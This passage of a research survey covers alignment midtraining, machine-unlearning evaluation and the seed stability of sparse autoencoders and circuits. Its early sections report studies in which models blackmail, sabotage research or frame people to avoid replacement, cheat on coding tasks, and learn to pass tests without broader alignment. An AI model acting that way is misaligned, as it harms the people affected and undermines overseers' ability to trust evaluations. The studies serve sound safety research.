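Another way to save compute is to run the experiment on a smaller model. Tice and colleagues pretrained only one size, but midtraining experiments give some reason to doubt that small models predict the behaviour of larger ones. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught models invented rules for assigning trading ships. Midtraining changed the behaviour of models with 12, 27 and 110 billion parameters, but had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any of the three doses they tried, up to 50 million tokens. Results from a larger model may not carry over to other sizes either. In *Inoculation Midtraining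 with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) found a reduction in misalignment at 120 billion parameters that did not reliably appear in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family.

The effect of midtraining also depends on the fine-tuning that follows. In the shipping task, a model could choose crews either by a charter of fairness rules or by price. Baines and colleagues midtrained the 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced the rate to 13%.

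In conversation, the two models still described and endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking a model about its principles was a poor proxy for how it would choose. Most of these results come from one seed per condition, but models of all three sizes were sensitive to conflicting examples.

Fine-tuning can also strengthen the effect. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) midtrained models on documents explaining the principles they should follow, then fine-tuned them on conversations that applied those principles. In the test, the model managed a company's email and could do harm to avoid being replaced. The two stages together reduced misaligned actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another, averaged over four seeds. Neither stage alone reduced them nearly as much, so testing only after midtraining would have missed most of the benefit.

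### OpenAI's follow-up

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about aligned AI, and another trained on the same number of documents about misaligned AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks to learn to reason. They received no safety training, because it might hide or strengthen the effect of the documents.

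On the original multiple-choice questions, the model trained on aligned documents did best, the one without extra documents came second, and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues had found, and all three models were more aligned than theirs. The gaps narrowed further on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold across seven other tests that used questions or conversations. These included giving advice that required weighing long-term harm and responding to real ChatGPT conversations selected because they tended to produce deception. On five of the seven, training on aligned documents led to about the same scores as training on misaligned documents. It led to better behaviour in a blackmail scenario but worse behaviour on a test of concern for human well-being.

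Both models did at least as well on all seven tests as the third model, which was trained without the extra documents. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent in the model, however the AI in the text behaves. But the third model wasn't trained on unrelated documents instead, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the text's subject from the effect of additional training. Baines and colleagues included such a control in their shipping experiments.

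In the last group of tests, the models had tools and longer tasks, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating. The three models did not differ significantly on average. The model trained on the aligned documents did best on some tests and worst on another.

These results come from one run per condition and a different training procedure, so they do not overturn the original finding about pretraining. They do show that a model can improve clearly on the multiple-choice questions without improving on average in more realistic tasks. The questions were a good measure of the documents' effect on similar dilemmas, but a poor proxy for their effect on the model's behaviour elsewhere.

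### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic found a similar gap when it tried to stop its Claude models from blackmailing people in fictional scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when this would serve its assigned goal. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different datasets and compared the rates.

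Training on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the AI behaved well, lowered the average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for the AI's decision lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set lowered it to about 1%. However, training on cases like the test did not improve the results of separate automated audits, which looked for misbehaviour in a wider range of situations.

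A second dataset contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. With 3 million tokens, it matched the improvement from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on the audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how the model should behave) and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Midtraining-style documents can therefore affect behaviour in situations they do not describe. These results might differ from OpenAI's because of the content of the documents or the training that followed, since both were different.

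The researchers wanted a better model and not just a better score, but training on cases like the test made the score an unreliable proxy for the model's wider behaviour. A test of a few scenarios is useful because a model that blackmails people in them is also more likely to misbehave elsewhere. Training on similar scenarios can change the model's answers on the test without changing its behaviour elsewhere, so the score no longer indicates how the model behaves outside the test.

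Suppose half of a developer's candidate models are broadly misaligned, and the test catches 90% of those while wrongly failing 10% of the good ones. A model that passes then has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If training on similar cases teaches the bad models to pass as often as the good ones, more models pass, but the chance that a passing model is misaligned rises to 50%, the same as before testing.

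Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to this situation. Anthropic had trained it on artificial scenarios resembling the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios that resemble a test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

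Kutasov and colleagues also compared many versions of their datasets on the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios, so the best versions may have done well partly because they suited those scenarios. The audits are better evidence for the advice dataset, provided the researchers did not also use them to choose between versions. Training and test were more directly linked in Tice and colleagues' work, because their artificial documents started from the article questions.

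## Checking unlearning against a model that never saw the data

Developers sometimes learn only after training that a model should not have used certain data. A person may ask a company to delete their photographs, or a court may find that the company had no licence for a set of books. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of such data from a finished model without the expense of retraining it from scratch. To test an unlearning method, researchers can run an experiment in which they do retrain the model without the data, then compare it with the unlearned model.

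Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make this comparison the definition of unlearning. Let S be the data the developer may keep and D the data to forget, with A(S, r) again the model trained on S with seed r. An unlearning procedure U alters the model trained on both. Unlearning is exact if

U(A(S + D, r), D) and A(S, r′)

have the same distribution over random seeds. Approximate unlearning allows a small distance between the two distributions, which researchers can measure in the models' weights or in their outputs. One common version, borrowed from differential privacy, sets two small numbers, ε and δ. The probability of any outcome for one kind of model may then be at most e^ε times its probability for the other kind, plus δ.

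### How many models to compare

Since retrained models differ from seed to seed, researchers need several of them to judge how close is close enough. Unlearned models often vary even more. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained 75 image classifiers with different seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on every classifier. The usual practice is to repeat only the unlearning, always starting from the same trained model. With I trained models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

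(σ_train² + σ_unlearn²/J) / I,

where σ_train² is the variance due to the training seed and σ_unlearn² the variance due to the unlearning seed. Extra unlearning runs shrink only the second term. For UNSIR, a method that disrupts the forgotten class with artificial noise and then repairs the rest of the model, the two variances averaged 38.6 and 22.9 for accuracy on a forgotten class. Ten unlearning runs on one model would leave a standard deviation of 6.4 points, while one run on each of ten models would reduce it to 2.5. A corrected version of another method, SSD, always gives the same result when it starts from the same model, so repeating it seems pointless. Yet its result had a standard deviation of about 21 points across trained models.

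The effect of unlearning also depends on a model's training history. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model trained along different paths diverged during unlearning. Runs with different seeds were close for the first few unlearning steps and then spread apart.

Running extra seeds is practical when the data to be unlearned was added during fine-tuning. Lanyon and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter language model on a standard unlearning dataset in about ten minutes.

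A retrained model is a poor reference if its training set still contains copies of the forgotten data. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) found that MMBench, a collection of questions about images, has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions, because each question recurs with its answers reordered. When they split the entries at random, about half of the questions to be forgotten also appeared in the data to be kept.

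### Why the lowest accuracy is the wrong goal

The simplest measure of unlearning is accuracy on the forgotten data, and many studies treat lower accuracy as better. For example, if a developer wants an image classifier to forget 1,000 photographs, this measure is the share of those photographs that the classifier still labels correctly after unlearning.

| Model | Forgotten photographs classified correctly | Distance from the retrained model |
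|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 6 points |
| Retrained without the photographs | 93% | 0 points |
| Unlearned with method A | 94% | 1 point |
| Unlearned with method B | 20% | 73 points |

The retrained model gets 930 photographs right without having seen them, because it learned what cats and lorries look like from other photographs. Method B has the lowest accuracy, but by the retraining standard it is worse than doing nothing. It may also expose the deleted data, because someone who finds that the model recognises most cats but not a particular set of them can guess that the developer tried to remove that set.

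Khan and colleagues found the same problem in models that answer questions about images. One original model correctly answered 99% of the questions to be forgotten, and the retrained model answered 81%. They measured distance from the retrained model by adding the gap in accuracy on forgotten questions to the gap on retained ones. The original model was only 0.19 away. Training on random wrong answers gave the lowest accuracy on forgotten questions at every learning rate, but at the highest rate it produced a model 1.49 away, the furthest of the six methods.

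Of the 234 unlearned models, 170 kept at least 70% accuracy on the retained questions. Among these, models with lower accuracy on the forgotten questions were usually closer to the retrained model (rank correlation 0.47 between accuracy and distance). Among the other 64, models with lower accuracy on the forgotten questions were farther from it, with correlations between −0.88 and −0.99. Lower accuracy on the forgotten questions is therefore a good sign only until it reaches the retrained model's accuracy, which a developer cannot know without retraining.

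### Membership inference and the average gap

Membership inference attacks use a model's behaviour to infer whether it trained on a given example. A simple attack measures the model's confidence, which tends to be higher on training examples. If the attack cannot separate examples the model was meant to forget from ones it never saw, researchers often count this as evidence of unlearning.

In experiments by Khan and colleagues, the attack's score was unreliable evidence of unlearning. On a scale where 0 is chance, the score for separating forgotten questions from new ones was 0.19 for one retrained model but only 0.01 for the original. Choosing the model with the lower score would have favored the original, even though it had trained on the questions and the retrained model had not. Across the unlearned models, the score had a rank correlation of only −0.14 with distance from the retrained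 model, and the confidence interval included zero. Khan and colleagues tested only a simple attack, and attacks adapted to each example can find traces that it misses.

Researchers also commonly compare several measures with the retrained model's values and average the differences. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report such measures in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* for networks made to forget a random tenth of the CIFAR10 training images. The unlearning method Random-label trains on the forgotten images with wrong labels, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights most relevant to those images. Unroll tries to reverse the updates that came from the forgotten images, and Sparsity pushes many weights towards zero. The last column averages the gaps from the retrained model in the other three columns.

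| Model | Accuracy on kept images (%) | Accuracy on forgotten images (%) | Success of membership attack (%) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 98.57 | 93.25 | 30 | 0 |
| SalUn | 98.66 | 98.53 | 29 | 2.1 |
| Random-label | 98.80 | 98.63 | 29 | 2.2 |
| Unroll | 99.36 | 99.21 | 30 | 2.3 |
| Sparsity | 92.72 | 90.56 | 42 | 6.8 |

SalUn, Random-label and Unroll have small average gaps because they match the retrained networks on two of the three measures. But they classify the forgotten images almost as well as the ones they kept, and more than five points better than the retrained networks. Sparsity comes closest to the retrained networks on the forgotten images but has by far the largest average gap. Averaging hides differences on the measure that most directly concerns forgetting, and adding test accuracy, as many studies do, would probably hide them further.

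### Forgetting a whole class

If the data to forget includes every picture of aeroplanes, a classifier retrained without that data never learns the label "aeroplane" and gets none of those pictures right. The unlearned model should also have zero accuracy on them, but it can reach zero without otherwise resembling the retrained model.

An unlearned model can differ from a retrained one in how it labels examples of the forgotten class. A classifier retrained without aeroplanes might call most of them birds or ships, because they look similar. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) shows that existing methods lower the probability of the forgotten class but don't reproduce how a retrained model divides probability among the other classes. A membership attack that uses the most similar remaining class can detect this. Fine-tuning the model towards an estimate of the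 retrained model's probabilities reduced the gap between unlearned and retrained models under this attack by 46% on CIFAR10, compared with the best earlier method.

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made classifiers forget one CIFAR10 class, froze all layers except the last, and trained a linear probe on the activations using labels for all ten classes. The table gives averages over the ten choices of forgotten class. Of the unlearning methods, NegGrad+ raises the error on forgotten images while lowering it on the rest, SCRUB trains a copy to disagree with the original model only on forgotten images, and SVD suppresses directions in the activations that distinguish the forgotten class.

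| Model | Output accuracy, other classes (%) | Output accuracy, forgotten class (%) | Probe accuracy, forgotten class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 93.98 | 94.02 |
| Retrained | 94.74 | 0.00 | 77.35 |
| SalUn | 93.19 | 0.00 | 92.57 |
| Random-label | 92.93 | 0.00 | 92.49 |
| UNSIR | 91.84 | 0.48 | 85.29 |
| SCRUB | 91.37 | 0.00 | 74.79 |
| NegGrad+ | 92.85 | 0.00 | 67.09 |
| SVD | 92.02 | 0.00 | 61.80 |

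All six unlearning methods look almost perfect when judged by output accuracy. After SalUn and Random-label, however, the probe could still recognise the forgotten class from the activations nearly as easily as before. High probe accuracy alone doesn't show that unlearning failed, because the probe also reached 77% on models trained without the class. Features learned from other pictures are enough to separate the class once the probe has labels. On CIFAR100, when a single class was forgotten, probe accuracy on that class was higher for the retrained models (85%) than for the original model (75%).

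Retraining only the final layer gives stronger evidence that a method can score perfectly by suppressing an output and leaving the rest of the network alone. The final layer computes each class's score by multiplying the activations by that class's weights. Turning the forgotten class's weights away from its typical activations is enough to stop the model from choosing the label. When only this layer was retrained, all six methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0.01% or less and kept 93–94% accuracy on the others, though the activations did not change.

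Gao and colleagues' remedy ties each class's weights to its average activations, so unlearning has to change the activations too. Combined with UNSIR, it lowered probe accuracy on the forgotten class to 31%, while output accuracy rose to 13%. They count low probe accuracy as a success even when it is below the retrained model's. By the retraining standard, 31% is much too low, for the same reason that 20% was too low in the example with 1,000 photographs.

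An unlearned model's activations can also be compared directly with the retrained model's. Of the 170 unlearned models that Khan and colleagues considered healthy, 132 moved closer to the retrained model's accuracies, but 159 moved further from its activations. This comparison used only one retrained model for each task and base model, trained with the same seed as the original. A model retrained with another seed might have been just as far from that one, so the result may partly reflect the shared seed.

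### Four benchmarks for language models

Researchers use "unlearning" for several goals in language models, and their benchmarks differ in whether they include a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues compare four of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Part of a fictional fine-tuning dataset | Yes |
| MUSE | A defined set of training texts | For membership inference only |
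| RWKU | Real-world knowledge | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cyber security | No |

TOFU measures how much probability the unlearned and retrained models give to correct answers relative to wrong ones, then tests statistically whether the two sets of values have the same distribution. Some later studies used TOFU without the retrained model and checked only whether the correct answers had disappeared. MUSE compares the unlearned model with a retrained one on membership inference, but for memorised text and facts it rewards low word overlap with the original. A model that refuses every question would score very well on that measure, even though a retrained model might still give a partly correct answer. RWKU uses many kinds of prompts, including adversarial ones, to try to draw out the knowledge. WMDP counts lower accuracy on its questions as success.

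A developer who wants to keep a model from helping with biological weapons may not care what a retrained model would do. If a model retrained without certain papers could still give dangerous help, matching it would be a failure. Yoon and colleagues accept this goal but want researchers to call it suppression or alignment. The right test is whether users can recover the capability. Earlier studies they cite recovered supposedly forgotten content by rephrasing questions, fine-tuning the model a little more or storing its weights at lower precision.

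Suppression can also fall short of unlearning. Suppose a company trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. The model could refuse every problem in that dataset and still keep the skill it gained. Unlearning would require the model to lose whatever part of the skill a model retrained without the data lacks, even if the company that trained it would rather keep that part.

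When retraining is too expensive, Yoon and colleagues recommend using the best available substitute and stating clearly what it stands in for. The substitute could be a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the data, or a smaller retraining study.

### Testing for independence without retraining

Zhang and colleagues propose a test that needs no retrained model. They argue that images used together in training leave a shared trace in the weights, so the model's activations on them should be statistically dependent. The test has four steps:

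1. Split the forgotten images into two random halves of n images and record the model's activations.
2. Compute HSIC = Tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)², a standard measure of dependence. K and L contain the similarities between activations within the first and second half, H removes averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix.
3. Shuffle the second half 200 times and compute the value each time.
4. Do the same for images known to be in the training data and for images known to be new. The forgotten images pass if the distribution of their values is closer to that of the new images.

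Zhang and colleagues first checked the test on retrained networks, where they knew which images the network had seen. With a tenth of the data removed and 1,000 images per test, the test's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.95 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10. For a smaller network, AllCNN, the score was 0.66, about the same as labeling every set of images as training data. The test also worked better late in training, when networks fit their training images more closely.

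They then applied it to the unlearned CIFAR10 networks, using the final layer's outputs. The test classified 87% of forgotten subsets as new for the retrained networks, 84% for Random-label, 52% for SalUn, 51% for Sparsity and 3% for Unroll. It separated Random-label from Unroll, even though their average gaps were almost the same. Unroll's low rate is plausible, because those networks still classified over 99% of the forgotten images correctly. But Random-label passed with an accuracy of 98.6%, far above the retrained networks' 93.3%, so a model could pass the test without behaving like a retrained one.

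The theory behind the test is also doubtful. HSIC detects dependence between paired measurements, such as the height and weight of the same people. Here the two halves have no natural pairing, and every shuffle creates another arbitrary one. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the value is

Tr(HKH) · Tr(HLH) / (n − 1)³,

which depends only on how spread out the activations are within each half. The test probably detects that training images produce a different spread from new images. That can be a real trace of training, but it is not dependence between images. The proof that Zhang and colleagues offer has a related problem, because it uses independence to cancel some terms and keeps others that the same step would cancel.

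A developer might therefore pass the test by adjusting the spread of activations on the forgotten images without removing what the model learned from them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their test avoids the gaming that comparisons of distributions allow, but they did not try optimising against it.

The test also needs suitable reference images, and in one experiment randomly chosen sets did not differ in the expected direction. It works better for checking the removal of a large random sample than the removal of one person's photographs, whose content alone could make them differ from the reference images.

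## Repeating training with new random seeds

A model trained with a different random seed can perform the same function with different components, so a finding about one model's components may not hold for other models trained the same way.

Papers use the term "seed stability" for three different experiments, and only one of them retrains the language model.

| What researchers repeat | What stays the same | Question |
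|---|---|---|
| Training the language model | The training recipe | Do other models trained this way have the same property? |
| Training the interpretability tool | The language model | Would another copy of the tool find the same things in this model? |
| The analysis | The model and the tool | Does the result depend on the examples or random draws in the analysis? |

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) repeats the analysis without retraining the network. A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to produce some behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. Researchers find it by running the network on a set of examples, and swapping a few examples can change the result. Anani and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of the pictures of each class, leaving out each picture with probability 0.6. They searched for a circuit in every subset and kept only the channels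 that they could be confident would appear in more than 95% of such searches. They prove that adding, removing or replacing any single picture would not change which channels they keep (the guarantee covers log(1.5 − 0.95)/log 0.6 changes, rounded down to one). They also report that circuits converge across random seeds, but those are seeds for the search procedure. The image classifier stays the same throughout, and a newly trained one might recognise crocodiles through other channels.

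### How sparse autoencoders work

Most of the evidence on retraining a tool concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Individual units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. An SAE rewrites the activations h at one point in the model in terms of a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

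The encoder, in the first line, turns h into a long list z of feature activations, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder, in the second line, rebuilds h as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec, each of which is the direction of one feature. If only features 12 and 90 are active, with strengths 3 and 1, then ĥ is three times column 12, plus column 90, plus the constant b_dec. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

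‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z),

where the first term is the reconstruction error and R(z) is a penalty for using many features. In the original ReLU design, σ removes only negative values and R is the sum of the activations. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it does not need the penalty.

Many researchers hoped that SAE features were the true units of a model's computation. If they were, a second SAE trained on the same activations from different starting weights should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. Because features have no fixed order, they looked for the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They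 did this separately for the encoder and decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees and is far above chance, since the similarity of two random directions in a 768-dimensional space is typically only about 0.04 away from zero.

Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of features were missing from all eight other SAEs. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would be missing from all eight, so some features must reappear far more reliably than others.

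The share also depends on the SAE's design and training. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger SAEs and more after longer training. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with only 15 features on activations averaged over whole sentences, and 93.3% of its features matched across five seeds.

Shared starting weights can make SAEs look more alike. A 2024 study used a public collection of SAEs and found good matches between features in neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from the collection's developers that every SAE in it had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

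### Ninety-six autoencoders on GPT-2

With two SAEs, researchers can estimate how much two dictionaries overlap, but not how reliably a particular feature returns. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the seventh layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once, and trained on a billion tokens in the same order. Only the starting weights differed. For each feature i in one SAE, they computed the reappearance rate

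p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / N,

where N is the number of other SAEs, here 95, and Xᵢ is the number of them with a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to feature i is at least 0.7.

The average rate was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. This average is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia-160M, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a different model and a smaller SAE.

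A single feature's rate can be estimated more precisely with more runs. With N comparison runs, the standard error of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a feature with a true rate of 0.75, it is 0.22 with four runs and 0.04 with 95. With four runs, such a feature has a 32% chance of appearing in all of them and looking perfectly stable. Estimating only the average rate over a whole dictionary takes fewer runs, because much of the error averages out over thousands of features.

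Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature unstable if its rate is at most 5% and stable if it is at least 95%. For this set-up, they report that 9.8% of features are unstable and 52.2% are stable in one comparison, but 8.0% and 44.7% in another. A difference in the number of runs could explain the gap, since with fewer runs more features meet one of these thresholds by chance.

Since unstable features are active on fewer tokens (0.18% on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), deleting equal numbers of each would have been an unfair test of their importance. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore set N stable features to zero in one test and 4N unstable features in another, then put the rebuilt activations back into GPT-2. Even at four to one, deleting unstable features barely changed the reconstruction and only slightly worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions. Deleting stable features did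 much more damage to both. However, these results are averages over many tokens. A feature active on one token in 10,000 hardly affects such an average, even if it matters a great deal when active, and safety researchers often look for rare behaviour.

With more training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Changing the type of SAE had a larger effect. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work with several values of k.

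| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable features (%) | Stable features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3 | 81.0 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8 | 71.6 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4 | 62.0 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8 | 52.2 |

The most stable type of SAE gives the worst reconstruction, so choosing by stability alone would reduce accuracy. The effect of size is less consistent. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 features lowered the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% in GPT-2's fourth layer, but raised it from 6% to 47% in Pythia-160M's seventh layer.

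### Different directions in the same subspace

A feature can fail to reappear even though the new SAE represents the same information. Suppose some of a model's activations can lie anywhere in a plane. One SAE learns three directions in the plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another learns directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can reach every point in the plane by adding positive amounts of at most two directions, so both reconstruct the activations perfectly. But each direction in one SAE is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature has a match at a threshold of 0.7.

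Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that unstable features in GPT-2 divide up a shared region of the activation space differently in each run. They estimated that stable features effectively fill about 620 of the 768 dimensions, while an equal-sized set of unstable features fills between 450 and 500. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also described a second SAE's unstable features nearly as well as the second SAE's own main directions did.

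They then built artificial data with known true features. Eighty features pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space, and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, while the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. The SAEs still recovered the plane itself far better than chance.

This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but the evidence that it does so in GPT-2 is weaker. A 450-dimensional region is much larger than a two-dimensional plane. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 59% of the squared length of an arbitrary vector, so some overlap between seeds is unavoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

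They also used the 96 runs to build a more stable SAE. They pooled features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and trained briefly starting from those. The resulting SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Some features became less reproducible during this extra training, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

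### Judging a feature from one run

Training dozens of SAEs for every layer takes a lot of compute, so a measurement on a single SAE that predicted stability would be useful. Reconstruction quality is a poor candidate, because SAEs can reconstruct activations almost equally well while learning different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data rather than the seed. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 17% and 29% of their features, respectively, closely matched a feature in the 500-million-token SAE. Two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens might not match each other much better, so the shortage of data may explain only part of the mismatch.

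Activation frequency predicts stability somewhat better. On average, unstable features fire less than half as often as stable ones, but the two groups overlap. Paulo and Belrose found many features that had no match in any other SAE but fired more often than features shared by all nine.

Automatic explanations are another candidate. A language model writes a short description of what the passages that activate a feature have in common. A model then uses the description to predict which of several new passages activate the feature, and its accuracy is the explanation score. In the experiments on GPT-2, which used 14 new passages per feature, a perfect score was about 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. Paulo and Belrose also found that features shared by more SAEs scored higher. But a feature can score well without having a good match in a second SAE. One feature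 for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865, although its closest counterpart in a second SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

The content of an explanation may be more useful than its score for telling whether a feature is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 39% of explanations of unstable features and 11% of explanations of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of explanations for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Given 100 labelled explanations as examples, GPT-5 used 100 new explanations to classify features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

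The test contained 50 stable and 50 unstable features, so sampling error alone gives an accuracy range of roughly 80% to 93%. It also left out features between these extremes, and real dictionaries don't contain equal numbers of stable and unstable features. Of every 1,000 features in the main GPT-2 set-up, about 98 are unstable and 522 are stable. A classifier that was right 88% of the time on both kinds would correctly flag 86 unstable features but wrongly flag 63 stable ones. More than 40% of the features it flagged would therefore be false positives, even before counting the 380 features in between.

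A feature's direction also gives some information about its stability. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the unstable features of one SAE from their decoder directions. It did almost as well on SAEs with other seeds, with an F1 score of about 0.73 for features that never reappeared. Researchers still have to train many SAEs on a layer to get the labels, but they could then use the classifier to screen new SAEs on the same layer.

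### High explanation scores on random models

A feature can have a good explanation without having come from the language model's training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The SAE features still had explanation scores close to those for trained models, though the gap was wider in small models than at the largest size tested, 6.9 billion parameters.

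This is probably because a random network still gives similar activations to every occurrence of the same word, so an SAE can find a direction for the word "tank" and a language model can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues tested a control in which each occurrence of a word got a new random vector, and explanation scores fell almost to chance. They also found that features from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety.

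Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison with a random GPT-2. Explanation scores could again be high, but very few features reappeared across SAE seeds. Retraining the SAE revealed a failure that the explanation scores did not show. GPT-5 might have detected the same failure from the text of the explanations, since features that respond to single words should produce recognisably narrow descriptions.

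### Ten seeds for each language model

A feature that reappears in all 96 SAEs is a reliable finding about one trained copy of GPT-2. To learn whether copies trained from other seeds would have it, researchers have to retrain the language model, which usually takes far more compute than retraining an SAE. *PolyPythias* provides models for this purpose, with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the data.

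Overall accuracy varied little between seeds, except for two of the ten largest models, whose training became unstable. Individual answers varied more. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and found values of about 0.5 at the end of training. On a test with four options and evenly spread answers, this means that two models agree on about 62.5% of the questions, compared with 25% by chance. Two models with the same score can therefore get different questions right.

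Models trained with different seeds can grow less alike even as they improve. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five of the ten runs at each size. The runs became more alike until about step 256, while they were learning how common each word is. They then diverged until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, although their predictions kept improving. After that, runs of the larger models slowly converged again, while runs of the smallest hardly did. By the end of training, the runs agreed most on frequent words and function words such as "the".

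The differences are larger inside the models. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examines the ten Pythia-160M runs on completing sentences such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave the keys to". All ten were 91% to 99% accurate. The study looked for the smallest set of attention heads, the components that move information between words, that carried the answer on at least 90% of prompts. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the last run, the smallest set found had five. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run but only 23.6% in another. A researcher with only the first of these models might have concluded that Pythia-160M does the task with one head.

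### Why a function recurs in different places

Induction heads are a well-studied case of a function that recurs. They help a model continue a repeated pattern. After the text "a b c a b", for example, the model should predict "c". This takes two steps:

1. A previous-token head copies information from each token to the next one, so the position of "c" also records that "b" came before it.
2. An induction head in a later layer starts from the final "b", looks for a position that records a preceding "b", finds "c" and copies it to the output.

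The function is useful for almost any text, so training favours it whatever the seed. But the network's architecture doesn't determine which heads implement it. The heads in a layer all read the same input, and the layer adds up their outputs, so swapping the weights of two heads doesn't change the layer's output. The previous-token head only has to be in an earlier layer than the induction head. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 66 pairs of layers and 144 pairs of heads for each, so even the simplest version of the circuit could form in 9,504 places.

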